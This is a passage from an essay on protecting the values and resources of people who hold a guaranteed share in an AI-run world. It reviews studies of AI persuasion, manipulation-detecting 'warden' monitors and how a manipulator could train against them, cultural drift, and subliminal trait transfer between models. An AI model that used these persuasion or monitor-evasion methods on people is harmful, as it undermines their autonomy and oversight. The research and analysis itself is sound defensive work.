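| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. No individual human did better than the AI's average.

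In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

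These people were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and the median conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes. Most people may not give that much attention to an argument they didn't ask for. But the owners of a share might, if the outsider trying to persuade them was also their business partner or adviser.

### Persuasion and accuracy

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral outlook. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals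 to moral outlook did worse than that simple instruction.

Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained one model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then used the reply it picked. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Tailoring arguments to personal information added less than half a point on average. An outsider may therefore be able to influence the owners without a detailed profile of each one or an especially large model.

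The most persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by about 16 points and get nearly 30% of its claims wrong.

The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 study, the proportion of a persuader's statements that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought it had lied.

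This makes fact-checking a limited defence. A checker could remove every false claim from a conversation and leave thirty true ones that all supported the same side. The owner would know more about that side, but might be further from the view she would have reached after hearing both.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg's team followed up the later experiments for longer. Among 2,782 people who rated the policies again 5 to 10 months afterwards, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 and found no remaining effect on donations. They had preregistered the main experiments but not these follow-ups.

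A single conversation therefore looks like a weak way to redirect a share for centuries, but outsiders could talk to the owners many times. Suppose each conversation moves an owner's opinion by 10 points, 40% of any shift survives each month, and the effects add up. Monthly conversations would eventually keep her opinion between about 7 and 17 points from where it started. Weekly conversations would eventually bring it to about 49 points just after each one. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The effect might level off much sooner, and advocates on the other side could push her back.

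### Opinions and deeper values

None of these experiments measured a change in anyone's deep values. A person who becomes more favourable to a housing policy may still care about fairness and a quiet street as much as before, but have new beliefs about what the policy would do. Factual arguments worked better than moral ones, which fits this explanation. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also weak evidence of what someone would do with a fortune.

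*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 53 participants recruited through the University of Hong Kong. They rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, then talked to a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change some of their ratings. For these, the chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below.

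Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings in the lenient condition fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strict condition, which included only 26 people, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more or less convincing than a neutral one.

These are changes in judgements about particular cases, and the effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and inconsistent. The design also has a weakness, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot pushed in the same direction. Teng and colleagues report analyses that rule this out as the explanation. The control ratings alone can't show whether it happened, because they started near the middle on average, so high and low ones could have drifted in opposite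 directions and cancelled out.

The lack of evidence about deep values is only partly reassuring. The woman who owns the farm never stopped caring about birds, but the agent changed one of her beliefs about what would help them, and that was enough to destroy the habitat. An outsider who wants one irreversible decision from an owner may only need to mislead her until she signs.

### Keeping outsiders at a distance

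The owners could refuse to talk to outside systems. This would remove most opportunities for deliberate manipulation, but the owners would lose news, friendships, discoveries and trade, and would find it harder to learn that they were wrong about something. The policy would also have to cover people who talk to outsiders, since an AI could persuade an owner's cousin, who could then persuade the owner.

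A milder rule would allow contact but limit outside systems to human-length messages at human speed. The 2026 experiments suggest that this would remove much of their advantage over expert humans. They would still be as persuasive as champion debaters, and could talk to millions of owners at once. The limit would also slow useful explanations. In the experiment, people who talked to the slower AI felt they had learned less and rated its arguments as weaker.

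Warnings are a much less burdensome defense. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants beforehand that AI systems can have motives other than accuracy and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the AI's effect on participants' views by about 48%. Also telling them which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, which is encouraging for owners who need to rely on an honest steward.

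The study has not yet been peer reviewed. It tested warnings given just before a single conversation, and an owner who saw the same warning every day for years might stop reading it. The experiments also didn't test whether warnings make people resist accurate arguments they would be better off accepting.

### AI advisers and filters

An adviser that follows the conversation could warn an owner of manipulation as it happens. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this with 120 people who each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, after discussing them with an AI. In half the conversations, the AI secretly tried to steer them towards a particular option. Without help, they chose that option 65.4% of the time. When a second AI, the "warden", sent them private advice if it detected possible manipulation, the figure fell to 30.4%.

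The warden ran on an older and weaker model than the AI it was watching. In more than 16,000 simulated conversations, in which language models also played the humans, wardens reduced successful manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even wardens much weaker than the manipulator reduced it by an average of 21 percentage points. This is one of the more encouraging results for owners whose stewards may be less capable than the systems around them.

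But the warden also interfered with honest advice. When the first AI had no hidden goal, people made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated sound advice about average returns as manipulation and strengthened people's existing fear of the worst case.

Whether this kind of adviser, a warden, is worthwhile depends on how often outsiders are dishonest. If the harm from a bad decision equals the benefit from a good one, these figures imply that a warden helps overall when more than about one in five conversations is manipulative. When a decision is irreversible, being misled could do far more harm than missing good advice, so a warden could be worth having even if manipulation were rare.

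*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) found that people may resist manipulation without recognising it. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant that used flattery, favoured certain brands or misled them in other ways. Live alerts reduced the rate at which participants followed the assistant's manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Neither explaining the tricks beforehand nor requiring a written response to the alerts helped significantly.

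Participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Flattery was among the hardest tricks to spot. People flagged it only 4% of the time and followed the recommendation in 77% of cases. Each group had about 30 people, so the comparison between kinds of alert is uncertain. Still, an owner's impression that nobody has manipulated her is clearly poor evidence that nobody has.

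A filter goes further than an adviser because it changes what the owner sees. *Proactive Defense* (2025) describes a "Defender" that receives a text and a list of its fallacies, then rewrites the text to correct them while keeping all the information. Its instructions are to return only the new version. A reader who saw only that version could not tell whether the Defender had removed a fallacy or a good argument that looked like one.

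A filter meant to protect the owner from manipulation can itself influence her. To decide which messages are manipulative, it needs an estimate of what she would think if nobody were misleading her. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the filter will tend to remove arguments against the error. Her opinions may then move towards the estimate, and if the filter also learns from her opinions, it will count the change as evidence that the estimate was right. Relying on any assistant carries risks, but a filter carries the additional risk of hiding evidence of its own errors.

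A shared filter is also an attractive target, because an outsider that influenced it would not need to approach billions of owners one by one. The owners could use several filters built by different people, keep the original messages available and ask for warnings instead of deletions. These precautions would make mistakes easier to find, but would also let more manipulation through and take more of the owners' time.

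### Delay and the race between attack and defence

Because persuasion fades, the owners could require two votes, a year apart, before they sold a galaxy or changed what the share was for. The British experiments suggest that most of the effect of a conversation before the first vote would be gone by the second. A two-week gap would probably be too short, since the changes that Teng's team measured hadn't faded by then.

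An outsider could respond by continuing its campaign throughout the year. Delay works better if the owners also limit contact with outsiders while a decision is pending, or give advocates for both sides equal time. Delay would also make the owners miss some good trades and respond more slowly to emergencies. An exception for emergencies would let them respond faster, but it would give outsiders a reason to make ordinary decisions look urgent.

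It's unclear whether defences like these could keep up with more capable persuaders. The 2025 study gives some reason to expect AI persuasion to improve gradually. It estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and a hundred times as much about 3.2. But two versions of GPT-4o that probably used similar amounts of computing power differed by 3.5 points because of their later training, so better training methods could bring faster improvement. There may also be limits to how far any method can persuade a person.

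The results on defence come from easier conditions than the owners would face. In the warden experiments, the manipulator never saw the warden's private advice, but a determined outsider could practise against a copy of the warden for as long as it liked and keep whatever worked. The conversations were also short, so the manipulator could not spend years being helpful before asking for anything.

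Resources also matter. If outsiders own 99% of the world and spend 0.01% of their resources on persuading the owners of the other 1%, those owners could match them with about 1% of their own. If the outsiders spent 1%, matching them would take almost the entire share. The owners' chances therefore depend heavily on how many outsiders have a reason to care what the owners think. Even equal spending would not remove asymmetric persuasion.

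## Cultural drift inside the share

The owners' values would change even if no outsider tried to persuade them. Suppose the woman who kept her farm as a habitat for birds leaves it to her granddaughter. Nobody lies to the granddaughter or tries to change her mind, but the films, songs and AI companions she grew up with rarely mentioned birds and often showed mown lawns. When her steward asks what she wants, she says a lawn, and the steward digs up the hedges to carry out her wishes.

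Value drift is a change over time in what people value, whether or not they would endorse the change on reflection. It happened in every generation before AI. The owners of a share need to know whether AI systems would speed it up or push it in a worse direction, and how to tell a loss from an improvement.

### How drift could redirect a share

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, without any AI system seizing power. Their cultural argument treats beliefs, habits and works of art rather as biologists treat genes, with the variants that get copied most becoming common. For a share, the argument has four steps:

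- AI systems make more of the songs, stories, news and advice that people encounter, and select more of what each person sees.
- The variants that spread are the ones that hold attention, cost little to produce or are easy for AI systems to reproduce.
- People form their values partly from the culture around them.
- The owners tell their steward what they now want, and the share follows.

The first step has begun, though nobody knows how far it will go. The second has some evidence behind it, since companies already test versions of their content against each other to find out which keep people watching. The idea that culture will come to suit AI systems is mostly conjecture. The fourth step is simply what a faithful steward does. The third is the weakest, because experiments have measured changes in people's words, style and opinions but not in their deepest values.

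The best example of culture that suits machines is Sydney, a moody, defensive and occasionally manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so Sydney became part of the text that companies use to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They think Sydney spread partly because AI systems can reproduce it easily, and acknowledge that it has done little harm.

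They worry more about losing an old safeguard. Until now, culture has depended on people to carry it, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can keep a belief in circulation, it can survive even if the people who hold it do badly.

A guaranteed share would preserve part of this safeguard, because the owners would have money to spend and anyone selling culture would have a reason to please them. It would weaken another part, because a community whose culture made its members lonely or foolish would keep receiving its income and so wouldn't lose ground to healthier neighbours. Competition between groups was a brutal way to eliminate bad ideas, but the owners would need a replacement for it.

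The speed of cultural change also matters. Suppose 1% of owners hold a new value, and it spreads 5% better than its rival in each round of copying. The odds that an owner holds it then grow by 5% per round, so half the owners will hold it after about 94 rounds. If a round takes a human generation of 25 years, that is more than 2,300 years, which leaves plenty of time to see what the new value does to people. If AI systems shorten a round to one year, it takes less than a century. Kulveit and colleagues fear that societies would then have too little time to develop cultural "antibodies", such as the habit of distrusting spam.

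### Whether the owners would notice

In the machine learning workshop paper *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) takes this argument further. Memetic capture is a process in which AI systems gradually displace people from producing, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can't recognise what has happened. Sahoo distinguishes between AI systems making culture, choosing who sees it, and replacing the friends, mentors and opponents with whom people work out what they believe.

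Sahoo calls the process "self-concealing". Someone who loses her job knows it, but someone whose tastes have changed judges the result by her new tastes, as the granddaughter does when she is pleased with her lawn. If the change is complete, asking the owners whether they are satisfied will not reveal it.

This is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, but Sahoo overstates the case. Generations overlap, and older people usually notice when younger ones stop caring about something, and often say so. Sahoo also claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and swung elections, but cites only a source from 2014 in support.

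Sahoo proposes measuring human influence directly, with an index that is a weighted average of four scores: the proportion of widely consumed culture that people make, the proportion of selection decisions they take, how much they interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. The owners of a share could track these figures without asking whether anyone was happy. However, the average can hide a collapse in one score, since 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 still give 0.7 with equal weights. The owners would do better to watch each score separately, though even then they would learn only who was shaping their culture, not whether it was getting worse.

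### Writing like an American

The clearest evidence that AI can make one culture more like another comes from research on writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

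Indian and American pieces on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where identical texts score 1. AI moved Indians' writing towards unaided American writing more than it moved Americans' writing towards unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right for 90.6% of pieces written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, which contained few obvious clues such as the names of dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

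The AI-assisted writing also lost some detail. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one using AI wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The second account was accurate but could have described many other festivals.

It is less clear that the suggestions changed what people preferred. Among the Indian participants, 54% chose an Indian public figure without AI and 44% with it. The AI always suggested Christmas as the first festival, yet 12.5% wrote about Christmas without AI and 13.9% with it. Agarwal and colleagues say their groups of 24 and 36 people were too small for firm conclusions. The Indian participants also let the AI write more of their text, 53% compared with 42% for the Americans, which may explain part of the difference between them.

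### The rise and fall of "delve"

People who accept an AI's suggestions may return to their own style when they stop using it. Speech is a better test of whether the influence lasts, because people can't paste AI text into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They have since extended their data to April 2026 and now have transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous.

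The estimate of how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared combines the usage of other words that had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table shows how far actual use was above or below this estimate.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
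| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rises in education and in the general sample could be chance, and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. But the pattern extended to other words. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by enough to rule out chance with some confidence. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trend in a separate set of more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences.

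The later fall in the use of "delve" is the most encouraging result for the owners of a share. By 2024, many people had learned that the word was a sign of AI writing, and speakers seem to have started avoiding it. OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so listeners may just have heard it less often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular, perhaps because few people associated them with AI. If that is the reason, people can resist influences they know about, but they are unlikely to know about most of them.

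In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The session was short, and people also pick up words from one another. These word choices don't affect a share, but its owners might pick up values from chatbots in the same way, without anyone noticing.

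### Finishing other people's sentences

Opinions are closer to values than vocabulary is. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose AI writing assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

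Sterling Williams-Ceci, with Jakesch and others, followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

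Warning participants about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce autocomplete's effect. But in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a warning roughly halved the influence of an AI that argued its case in conversation. Autocomplete may be harder to resist because a suggestion that finishes your sentence doesn't feel like somebody else's argument.

The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so the experiments fall between manipulation and drift. An accidental bias might have much the same effect, since few participants recognised the deliberate one. But these experiments, like those on persuasion, measured opinions rather than deeper values, and a survey straight after a writing task is weak evidence of what someone will want in twenty years.

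### Models that learn from the people they influence

AI companies train models on what people write, and people then read what the models write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this feedback entrenches the beliefs people already have, reduces diversity and can lock in false beliefs. In its mathematical model, a community with this feedback and moderate mutual trust is certain to settle on a false belief. Simulations in which language models play the people show how this might happen.

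A simpler example shows the basic error. Suppose the available evidence happens to favour a false belief by odds of 6 to 5. An AI summarises what everyone thinks, and people treat the summary as new evidence, as strong as everything they already had. Each round of this squares the odds, so after five rounds they reach about 340 to 1 without any new evidence.

Real people also get information from other sources. Engineers who share a false belief about steel will eventually see a bridge fall down. But when a community gradually stops caring about birds, no comparable failure exposes the mistake, so outside evidence may correct mistaken values less reliably than mistaken facts. This is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously for a share, though we cannot tell from the models and simulations how strong the feedback is among people.

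Having many owners gives less protection if they all talk to the same few AI systems. The same is true of having many stewards if they had similar training. Suppose ten communities each have an even chance of losing some valuable tradition over a century. The chance that all ten lose it is about one in a thousand if they drift independently, but one in two if one AI system shapes them all in the same way. Yakura and colleagues illustrate a related point with a simulated network, where a speaker who never changes her choice of word influences far more people from a central hub than from a random position, including some who never speak to her directly.

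### When a change is a loss

Drift lowers fidelity only if it moves values away from what the owners would endorse on reflection, and plenty of change does not. In an online exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai suggested that superintelligent AI would mediate most conversations between people, which would change values more than any earlier communications technology had. Christiano agreed that the effect would be larger, but he was less worried about the consequences.

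He pointed out that an aligned AI would be trying to limit unwanted effects on people's values, even if imperfectly. He also thought it plausible that the social changes of the past few centuries had caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will. His examples were new kinds of work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion. He saw no principled reason to expect those changes to be good and the changes from AI to be bad. Still, he thought people lose something through careless drift even when the results are good. People today could let their values develop in whatever way they would most endorse, and they give up that option whenever their values change with less reflection than was possible.

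Christiano made an exception for sharp breaks with past conditions. Even if ordinary discussion has tended to improve people's values, that is weak evidence about what it will do under completely different conditions. A sudden jump in the power of persuasion is one such break, and he thought people should be unusually cautious about it.

He also thought it hard to justify caring ten times as much about preventing drift as about preventing the extinction of people who had drifted. If the ideal future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the drifted future v, then preventing drift gains 1 − v, and saving the drifted people from extinction gains v. Caring equally about both implies that v is 0.5, while caring ten times as much about drift implies that v is only about 0.09. But even at 0.5, drift would be as bad for the owners of a share as losing half of it to theft would be for an owner with linear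 values.

History partly supports his relaxed view. Many societies have ended slavery, given women the vote and become less cruel to children, and few people today would undo the changes to restore their ancestors' values. A steward that had protected the values of 1700 against all drift would have prevented those changes.

People tend to approve of where the history that shaped their values has led, as the granddaughter approves of her lawn, and they might have been equally proud of a different result. But the case for abolition had more behind it than the approval of later generations. Enslaved people objected at the time, and abolitionists appealed to religious and moral principles that many slaveholders already professed. A change has more in its favour if people can defend it to those who hold the old values than if only its beneficiaries find it attractive.

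### A test for endorsed change

To turn this idea into a practical test, the owners could choose two panels by lot, one of people who still hold an older value and one of people who hold the newer one. Both panels would learn how the change came about, including what AI systems had recommended and who had profited from it. They would then have several months to hear arguments from both sides and vote in private. The change would count as endorsed if most members of each panel accepted it, and as a loss if most members of each rejected it.

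The change in attitudes to left-handed children would probably pass. Teachers once forced them to write with their right hands, but most of those teachers would surely have stopped if they had understood that left-handedness does no harm. Suppose instead that people start to quarrel more with their relatives because AI systems promote whatever holds attention, including quarrels. Both panels would probably vote against that change once they knew its cause.

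But suppose grandparents value friendship with people who have needs of their own and might walk away, while their grandchildren prefer AI companions who are always patient. Both panels know how the companions work, who profits from them and how they affect health. After months of thought, the grandparents still believe their grandchildren are missing something essential, and the grandchildren still think their grandparents put up with a lot of unnecessary loneliness. The test cannot decide between them, and more information may not help, because each panel relies on the disputed values when it reflects.

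The test also needs somebody who still holds the older value. Once those people are dead, the owners could ask an AI to predict how the dead would have voted. In the discussion below Christiano's post, one commenter distinguished a person's own reflection from an AI's prediction of where it would lead. The distinction matters here because an AI trained mostly on the grandchildren's culture might misjudge the grandparents, who could no longer correct it. The owners could avoid this problem by running the panels while both generations are alive, but they would have to spot the change early.

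### The Amish and the Irish language

Kulveit and colleagues think human culture could flourish while becoming marginal. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, although their cultures have little influence in the states around them. The owners of a share could accept being marginal if their culture stayed healthy, but the experience of two other minorities shows that outcomes can vary widely.

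The Amish are a Christian group, mostly in the United States, who speak a German dialect at home and restrict their use of modern technology. Researchers at Elizabethtown College estimate that there were about 400,000 Amish in 2024, up from about 178,000 in 2000. Roughly 85% of children raised Amish join the church as adults, and couples typically have five or more children.

Irish has had much stronger official support. The 1937 constitution made it Ireland's first official language, the state teaches it in schools, and it protects a group of mostly western districts called the Gaeltacht, where Irish survived as a community language. In the 2022 census, nearly 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, about 6% more than in 2016. Yet only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside the education system, down from about 77,000 in 2011. In the Gaeltacht, the number of these daily speakers fell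 from about 23,000 to about 20,000.

Much of the contrast comes from who controls everyday life. Amish children usually attend Amish schools, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed their parents to end formal schooling after the eighth grade, at about 14. Members mostly work, worship and marry within the community. Local churches also decide which technologies members may use, often based on how a device would affect family and community life. For example, an Amish business might keep a telephone in a shed outside, so it can take orders without calls interrupting dinner.

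The Irish state could print road signs in Irish and pay for lessons, but it couldn't make people speak Irish at home. Most jobs and films were in English, and most potential spouses spoke it. The Gaeltacht, the officially Irish-speaking areas, had no border to keep English speakers out, and few Irish speakers would have wanted one. Like the Gaeltacht, a guaranteed share has a secure legal position, but the law protects the share's resources and leaves its owners' daily habits open to outside influence.

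Family size also accounts for much of the Amish growth. If each couple has five children and 85% stay, each generation is about 2.1 times as large as the last. Even with the same retention, if each couple had two children, the community would shrink by 15% each generation and be a fifth of its original size after ten.

High retention does not prove endorsement either. Amish adults choose whether to be baptised, and many have seen something of life outside by then. But someone who left school at 14 and could lose much of her contact with her family if she broke her baptismal vows has strong reasons to stay, whatever she would think after informed, unpressured reflection. By copying Amish methods, the owners could preserve a culture for centuries that its members would have rejected if they had been freer to compare it with others. Some Irish families, meanwhile, may have been right by their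 own standards to raise their children in English rather than Irish.

Two cases also can't establish a rule. The Amish are well known partly because they survived, while other strict communities, such as the celibate Shakers, have almost disappeared. Irish had been declining through British rule, famine and emigration long before the state protected it. And neither minority faced anything like an AI companion that learns what each child enjoys. Amish parents can see a television and refuse to have it in the house, but owners who relied on AI to run their share could not so easily keep it away from their children.

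## Dependence on outside systems

Even the Amish buy steel, cloth and medicine from people who don't share their way of life. The owners of a guaranteed share would probably buy much more, because outsiders would control most of the world's factories, power stations and laboratories. Suppose the woman with the bird habitat has a faithful manager and has never changed her mind about the birds. Her pond fills from a stream that crosses her neighbour's land, and he will let the water through only if she clears the reed beds, so he can influence what lives on her farm without entering it.

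The owners of a share would need chips, energy and somewhere to run their computers. They would also need AI models to act as stewards, data to train them on, and advice about questions too difficult to work out alone. Anyone who supplies these things could influence how the owners use their share, even if the supplier never takes any of it.

### Chips, land and energy

Kulveit and his co-authors use the term "relative disempowerment" to describe people staying rich in absolute terms but gradually losing economic influence compared with AI systems. In their scenario, people might live well on investments or state payments while AI systems made more and more of the economic decisions. Growth would be fast and the usual statistics would look healthy, but almost all economic activity might eventually go into huge computing projects with goals that mean nothing to people.

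Today's economy responds to people largely because it depends on them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A company that ignored what people want would have trouble finding customers and staff.

A guaranteed share limits this decline, because people would always have 1% of the world's resources to spend. But companies would still have less reason to make things that only people want. Suppose the owners want their stewards to run on a chip that independent engineers can inspect, which costs £50 billion to design and £100 each to make. If everyone wanted this chip, buyers might order a billion, and the design cost would add £50 to the price of each. If only the owners wanted it and they ordered 10 million, the design cost would add £5,000. Most owners would probably settle for whatever chip the outsiders use.

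Economic growth would reduce this problem, because the cost per chip depends on how many chips the owners buy, not on their share of the market. In an economy a hundred times larger, the owners alone could order a billion chips. A small minority with unusual tastes could therefore do well in a very rich world, unless design costs grew as fast as the economy.

Growth helps less with things in fixed supply. Kulveit and colleagues also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Farms cover more than a third of the world's land, so 1% of the world's land could not feed eight billion people by present methods. People who held only that share would have to trade something else for food, such as claims to distant galaxies. A settlement that gave people enough farmland, water and power stations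 would leave them less dependent than one that gave them 1% of everything.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

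Cursor's users lost access to OpenAI's models because OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, not to anything the users had done. *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, who said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". The owners of a share might make the same assumption about whoever hosts their steward.

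The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI first extended Cursor's access beyond the deadline, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds stronger protections for how the models and their outputs are used, apparently giving OpenAI more control over what its customer can do.

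A cutoff would have done only limited damage, because OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) also reports that Anthropic, a rival supplier, promised more computing capacity for its own models in Cursor. As a rough rule, a supplier can demand no more than it would cost the customer to manage without it. If a share's owners would lose £100 billion by having no steward but could switch to an equally good one for £5 billion, their present steward can't demand much more than £5 billion. If every steward relied on the same company, the owners would have no such protection.

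Trade also makes suppliers dependent on their customers. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French news article, reports speculation that OpenAI wanted to increase its revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to it. Nobody has confirmed either motive, but both would have given the companies a reason to settle.

This mutual dependence protects the smaller side less when the other side is much larger. Suppose trade between the owners and all outsiders is worth 0.2% of the world's resources to each side. If it ended, the owners would lose a fifth of what they have, while the outsiders would lose about one part in 500. But outsiders won't always act together, and a supplier that controlled 0.1% of the world's resources and sold mostly to the owners would depend heavily on them. The owners might be wise to buy from several such suppliers even if one giant company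 charged less.

The settlement could also require suppliers to serve the owners on the same terms as everyone else, as many countries require of electricity companies. A supplier then couldn't single the owners out, but it could still stop offering a product to everybody.

### Rented and open models

AI companies regularly withdraw old models. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave customers six months' notice before shutting down several models, including GPT-5. Versions that customers had trained for their own purposes stop working the same day. Owners who had spent years teaching a rented steward their values could have six months to teach a replacement.

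The owners could avoid this by using open models, whose makers publish the numbers that define them so that anyone can run a copy. A supplier can't switch off a copy that runs on the owners' own computers. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters for a steward that looks after hedges, but it might matter a great deal for one that negotiates with more advanced systems. The gap could also widen if companies stopped publishing models that are very expensive to train.

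Open models also come from outside suppliers. Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report, Cursor has since told two US congressional committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open models. Its existing copies would still work, but political pressure can make a model difficult to use even when nobody can switch it off.

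### Subliminal learning

An open model also comes with whatever tendencies its maker trained into it, and the owners could introduce more by training it on data from outside systems. They would presumably check that data first. But Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Their main experiment worked as follows:

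- They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers.
- They threw away any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
- They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
- They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The base model chose owls 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Cloud and colleagues also passed on traits, some of them harmful, through code and written reasoning. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, unless the two models already behaved very similarly.

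A simplified version of their mathematical explanation shows why a shared base matters. Let θ stand for the numbers that define the base model, and let the teacher be θ + d, where d is a small change. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jd, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the numbers. The student starts at θ. One small training step towards the teacher's output, with squared error as the measure of distance, changes the student's numbers by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

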